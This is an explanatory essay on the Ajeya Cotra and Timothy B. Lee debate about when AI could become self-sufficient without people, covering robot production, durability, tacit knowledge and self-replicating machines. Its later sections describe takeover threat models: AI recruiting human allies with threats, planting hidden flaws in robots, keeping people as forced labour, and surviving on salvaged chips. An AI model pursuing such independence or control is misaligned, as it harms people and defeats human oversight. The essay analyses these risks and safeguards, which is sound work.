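Investors would behave like this only if robots were very profitable. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker on $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. It would earn $720 a day. If nobody could repair them, a pair of Wuji Hands could lose more than that in value in a day of warehouse work. Simple grippers would avoid most of this cost, and Binder thinks they are enough for most tasks. Robots doing the other tasks won't earn the profits he describes until hands are cheaper or last longer.

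Governments could also ban an automated economy. Binder thinks regulation would delay growth but not stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer and stronger within a few years, and some country would be unable to resist that. This argument is persuasive for steel, solar panels and simple robots, which many countries can make. It is less persuasive for the most advanced chips, because every plant that makes them needs lithography machines from ASML, and a few governments acting together could stop ASML from supplying new ones.

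## When could AI do without people? The dispute between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee

Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could do without people altogether, and they debated the question in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. They agree about much of what robots can do today, but their best guesses for that date are at least 40 years apart.

### What counts as self-sufficient

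In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone. A population of AI systems would reach it if, with its chips, industries and robots, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

The word "indefinitely" makes this standard demanding. The AI systems would have to repair whatever wore out. They could multiply for a while on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but then they would need new chips, buildings and power plants. Over longer periods they would have to replace materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. An AI population that could only keep existing data centres running for 50 years on stockpiled spare parts would not qualify.

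Cotra prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, Cotra disagreed, but she didn't think the argument was worth much effort, because people interpret such definitions very differently. People would find it harder to disagree about what it means for the machines to keep running after everyone died.

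The milestone also depends on what companies have built. An AI that could run a power station does not count if people still run all the power stations and there are no robots on site. Cotra sees this as an advantage, because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to. But nobody can test whether the milestone has been reached, and she expects a period when a few people still work in the supply chain and it is unclear whether AI could manage without them.

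### The forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra also gave a 2.5 per cent chance that it would happen by the end of 2026. She imagined AI systems that outperformed the best human experts and quickly worked out how to run industry with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots then made each year, or with other machines. As of early December there is no sign of this, which is consistent with so low a forecast.

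Much of Cotra's confidence comes from progress in AI research. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to be able to continue AI research without people within a couple of years, and to matter more to that research than people do a couple of years after that. She thinks the resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The main remaining tasks would be to make enough robots and put AI in charge of them.

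Lee's doubts come from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits held them back. He drew a similar lesson from Waymo's slow expansion. These are useful warnings, though a robot that could do most manual work would attract far more investment than a delivery robot.

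Even with a working prototype as capable as a person, Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. How long this takes depends mostly on how fast production doubles. If production starts at N₀ robots a year and doubles every D years, it reaches N after

t = D × log₂(N / N₀)

years. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière, so reaching 100 million a year would take 12.6 doublings.

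| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Years to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | humanoids, 2022 to 2025 | 6 |
| 9 months | Denain and Rivière's assumption for humanoids by the end of 2027 | 9 |
| 1 year | Binder's automated economy | 13 |
| 3 years | average for all types of robot | 38 |

Cotra's forecast fits the first two rows and Lee's fits the last. Much of their disagreement could therefore be about whether growth in humanoids stays as fast as a new product's or slows to the pace of robots in general. The shortage of precision gearboxes makes the first row unlikely, but an AI population might need far fewer than 100 million humanoids.

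### Minds or bodies

Companies make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but most of these robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them is not good enough. Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Cotra replies that, in that case, the AI would already have many robot bodies to use, and factories would be making more every month.

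Lee does not think those bodies would be good enough. He doubts their balance and, for much the same reasons as Brooks, their hands. He also doubts that robots can soon match the human body's energy efficiency and durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, while a person can work for decades.

Mascot's work at JET supports Cotra's view, since two grippers were enough once a person supplied the skill. Binder agrees with Cotra, noting that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century but could neither see nor think. Lee concedes part of this point, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. His case therefore depends much more on the robots' durability than on their dexterity.

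### Does durability improve on a predictable curve?

Cotra asked Lee to imagine that everyone agreed robot bodies were good enough and that production was doubling every year. She asked whether we should then extrapolate, as people do with solar panels and batteries. Lee accepted this for manufacturing costs, which tend to fall by a similar percentage each time production doubles, but he did not accept it for repairs.

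A simple formula shows why the distinction matters. Leaving out electricity, a robot costs

price / working life + cost of a repair / MTBF

per hour, where MTBF is the mean time between failures. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts 10,000 hours and needs a $500 repair every 200 hours. It then costs $10 an hour to buy and $2.50 to repair. If the price falls by 20 per cent with each of 12.6 doublings, the robot ends up costing about $6,000, or 60 cents an hour. Repairs now make up most of the cost, but the total is only $3.10, far below most wages in rich countries. If the same robot broke down every 20 hours, repairs alone would cost $25 an hour, and making the robot cheaper would hardly help.

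Reliability tends to improve with experience, because engineers find faults and remove them. Figure redesigned its robot's troublesome forearm, and Unitree's robots can now work longer before they overheat. But the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find. Lee compares this to Waymo, whose software handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, when it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 per cent would take. Cotra's extrapolation is reasonable for the number of robots and their price, but nobody yet has the data to extrapolate how long the robots last.

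### Specialised machines and a few people

Lee thinks a factory that wants to automate a job will usually find a simpler robot that can do 90 per cent of the work and is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid. The factory then needs a person only to put a box of parts next to the robot. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs like this, hire people for the rest and expand the whole system. He thinks people and robots will work together for a long time because no company gains much by removing the last few people.

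Cotra expects physical work to follow the history of software. Programmers wrote specialised programs for arithmetic and chess, but models became able to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, when developers trained them on very broad data. She thinks mining, construction and repair involve so many unexpected problems that automating them will require general-purpose robots.

The analogy works better for software than for robot bodies, because copying a general model costs almost nothing, while each extra joint makes every robot more expensive. But general software can control specialised machines. Physical Intelligence's models, for example, already run on several kinds of robot. A mix of general software and specialised machines therefore seems likelier than a world full of humanoids, and it could still replace people.

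Lee's economic argument is strong for ordinary factories, where human labour is cheap and already nearby, but weaker where labour is scarce or the site is dangerous. It also considers only what companies will pay for. An AI trying to become independent of people, or a government that wanted factories without workers, might pay to automate the last 1 per cent of the work even at a loss.

### Can AI learn what chip workers know?

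Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Much of the industry's expertise is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. For example, thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

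Cotra gives two reasons to think that AI could acquire this knowledge. Companies could train AI systems on the work itself, because automating it would be profitable. AI might also become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Cotra and Lee disagree about the profit from replacing a chip plant's workers with machines. Lee points out that this would save their wages but might not make the plant run faster, and he expects that companies have already automated most of the routine work. Cotra thinks the gain would come from building more plants, because AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable but suspects that the main bottleneck is expertise that is hard to transfer to other countries. If he is right, companies have even more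 reason to teach that expertise to an AI.

Lee's thought experiment also removes the experts before anyone has asked them what they know. In practice companies would automate while the experts were still at work, so AI systems could watch them and ask questions. Knowledge further up the supply chain is the most likely to be missed. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, noted that thousands of components go into the process and that there may be much less incentive to train AI on most of them. Cotra again points to general-purpose robots, which would not need separate training for every supplier.

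Learning by trial and error would also take time. An advanced wafer takes roughly three months to go through a plant, so an AI would wait that long for each finished batch, however fast it could think. It could test single steps much sooner and run many trials at once. A very capable AI with working robots would therefore take far longer than a few weeks, but probably not decades.

### Growing machines instead of building them

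Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. Very capable AI systems could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She suggests AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines that resemble bacteria and use common elements such as carbon and oxygen to reproduce within hours.

Living things show that physics allows something like this. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman notes that a human brain runs on 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. NVIDIA's humanoid for laboratories draws more than three times as much as a body. Biological growth is also extremely fast. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so if it doubled every hour and never ran out of food, its descendants would weigh a tonne after

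log₂(10⁶ g / 10⁻¹² g) ≈ 60 hours.

If AI systems developed such machines, the time needed to build more of them would therefore hardly matter. Almost all the uncertainty is about how long they would take to invent.

Lee compares building machines that heal to building aircraft. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere close to building one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Machines that heal might similarly require a completely different technology that takes decades to develop, though Lee thinks enough intelligent AI would probably find a way.

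This is the hardest part of the dispute to settle, because there is no trend to extrapolate. Bacteria show that self-copying machines can exist, but not how to make one that runs an AI model or builds a power plant. Laboratory experiments also take time. Cotra says only that she finds it hard to show that the probability is very low. Anyone who gives this route even a 10 per cent chance within ten years should be less confident than Lee, regardless of progress in humanoid robots.

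### How many people does AI need?

AI might need far fewer people, or people with far less training, long before it can do without people entirely. Cotra asked Lee about a world in which millions of robots do most of the work and AI directs just a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces.

Lee thinks AI could run a society through such workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes people would refuse. But he thinks AI would need tens of millions of them, because the work is spread across so many mines, forests and cable ducts. He later said he did not know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

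Instructions can't replace all skill, either. Most of JET's trainee operators never reached the standard for the hardest tasks, and instructions through an earpiece can identify which bolt to turn but can't convey how turning it should feel. Most tasks are easier than that, so a society run this way might need many untrained people and far fewer skilled ones.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Lee agrees, but nobody has counted them. A count would have to start with how many AI systems must be kept running, then list the work at every layer, from mines to data centres, and who or what does it.

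It would also have to distinguish between the people who now work for AI and the people AI could not do without. Suppose that 10,000 people run a regional power grid and data centres use 5 per cent of its electricity. Allocating workers in proportion to electricity use gives 500. But 500 people could not run the whole grid, and engineers would have to work out how many it would take to run only the parts that supply the data centres. The workers also need food, housing and doctors, and so do the people who supply those. Stocks matter too, since a mine with a year's supply in storage could lose all its workers without affecting any AI for a year.

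In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring progress by what would happen to output if the people left. Today, every major industry would produce nothing, however many machines it has. An industry reaches what Cotra calls "adequacy" when its machines could just barely continue alone. At "parity", losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing all the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because their help would no longer be worth the trouble. In AI hardware production, adequacy is close to self-sufficiency. This scale is easier to define than a count of essential people, but it does not show a decline from ten million of them to ten thousand, since output would still fall to zero if they left.

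### Does dependence on people protect them?

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, so it seems that an AI that wanted to keep running would have to keep people alive until it was self-sufficient. Cotra accepts this. Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND reaches a similar conclusion in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so an AI that set out to cause extinction would have to keep operating after society had collapsed. By this reasoning, an AI's dependence on people offers some protection even if the AI does not care about its own survival.

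This protection is real, but it does not prevent enormous disasters short of extinction, and it would fail if an AI wrongly believed that it could manage without people.

An AI could seize power without killing the people it needs. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes, RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI in control could wait as long as it liked before killing anyone. People would have reason to expect an AI that needed their work to keep them alive, but they might not be free. Essential workers have some power because they can strike or sabotage the machines, but forced labour has still supported whole economies for generations.

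Binder makes a related point about governments, which have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. That need has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and Binder warns that full automation could let every government do the same. Dependence on human labour may therefore protect people from their rulers as well as from AI.

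People might also help an AI without realising what they are helping with. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if there were enough of them. He estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies with promises or threats, and have them rent servers and buildings for the AI.

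Lee answered this in a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. Suppose an AI had a trillion dollars and wanted to build an army of robots. A large factory needs permits, and officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. A remote island would need a port and an airport first, and deliveries to it would attract attention. Lee's objection is strong against an army built in secret, but the AI might not need to build one if companies were already making millions of robots for ordinary work. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could help build hidden flaws into such robots that would let an AI take control later.

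Lee's preferred safeguard is for people to keep control of the physical world. One reader proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, and another suggested that repair robots should take orders only from an operator on site, who could supervise up to ten of them. The second rule would cost less, but it would be hard to enforce worldwide because a hidden wireless connection is harder for an inspector to spot than dexterous hands. Under either rule, countries would lose some of the economic benefit of robots, so they would be tempted to break it.

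### Could a few robots start again?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that an AI would need a working economy. He imagines that everyone has died and that one AI, as clever as John von Neumann, runs on a chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each chip and panel can run another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from salvaged parts. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips may last decades if the AI keeps them cool and clean. Eventually the AI could make simple chips with electron beams, a method that is far too slow for today's industry but needs much simpler machines.

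This plan could continue if the power grid failed, although the AI would have to rewire any home solar panels that switch off when the grid does. The plan also seriously challenges Lee's estimate of tens of millions of people, which is the number needed to run a modern economy. An AI relying on salvage would not need a mine in Chile for a long time.

The plan is much more vulnerable to breakdowns. Suppose that each of the two robots fails on average after 200 hours, that a repair takes 40 hours because robots are slow at it, and that the partner keeps working in the meantime. If λ is the failure rate and μ the repair rate, the average time until both are broken at once is

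(3λ + μ) / 2λ² = (0.015 + 0.025) / 0.00005 = 800 hours

or about a month. With an MTBF of 2,000 hours the same calculation gives six years. This assumes that the robots can fix every fault and never run out of parts. A few hundred robots would be far safer than two, and Byrnes expects that many would be available in practice.

Byrnes also assumes that the AI fits on very little hardware, whereas today's best models run on servers with several expensive chips each. If the salvaged panels last 30 years, the AI has about that long to make its own. That is a long time for an AI that can already do any job with its robots, but it is close to Lee's estimate for restarting chip plants without the people who know how they work. Byrnes's scenario is unlikely to work with today's robots, but it suggests that the danger could begin well before robots had taken over the whole economy.

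### What would change their minds

At the end of the debate, Cotra and Lee each said what they would watch over the next two or three years. The table shows where those things stood in December 2026.

| What to watch | Who named it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoids made | both | about 16,000 in 2025, and still growing |
| Quality of robot hands | Cotra | close to human in range of movement, far behind in durability |
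| General-purpose robot skills | Cotra | clear progress, with some models learning a task from one demonstration |
| Cost of humanoids | Lee | falling fast |
| How easily humanoids can be repaired | Lee | no maker publishes a mean time between failures |
| Share of the AI supply chain that machines run | Cotra | nobody has mapped it |

Most of the measurable signs have moved in Cotra's direction. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number has risen, but most buyers in 2025 wanted them for research or publicity, so the rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra said she would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated, and it has not.

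Lee and Cotra would disagree about what it means if robots improve quickly but companies buy few humanoids. Lee will conclude that people still have an essential role. Cotra would count any machine that takes over a human task in the supply chain, humanoid or not, though she accepts that the last few tasks might require humanoids or something more exotic.

Cotra also wants to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. If not, engineers would still be missing something basic about how hands work, and Lee's longer timeline would look more plausible.
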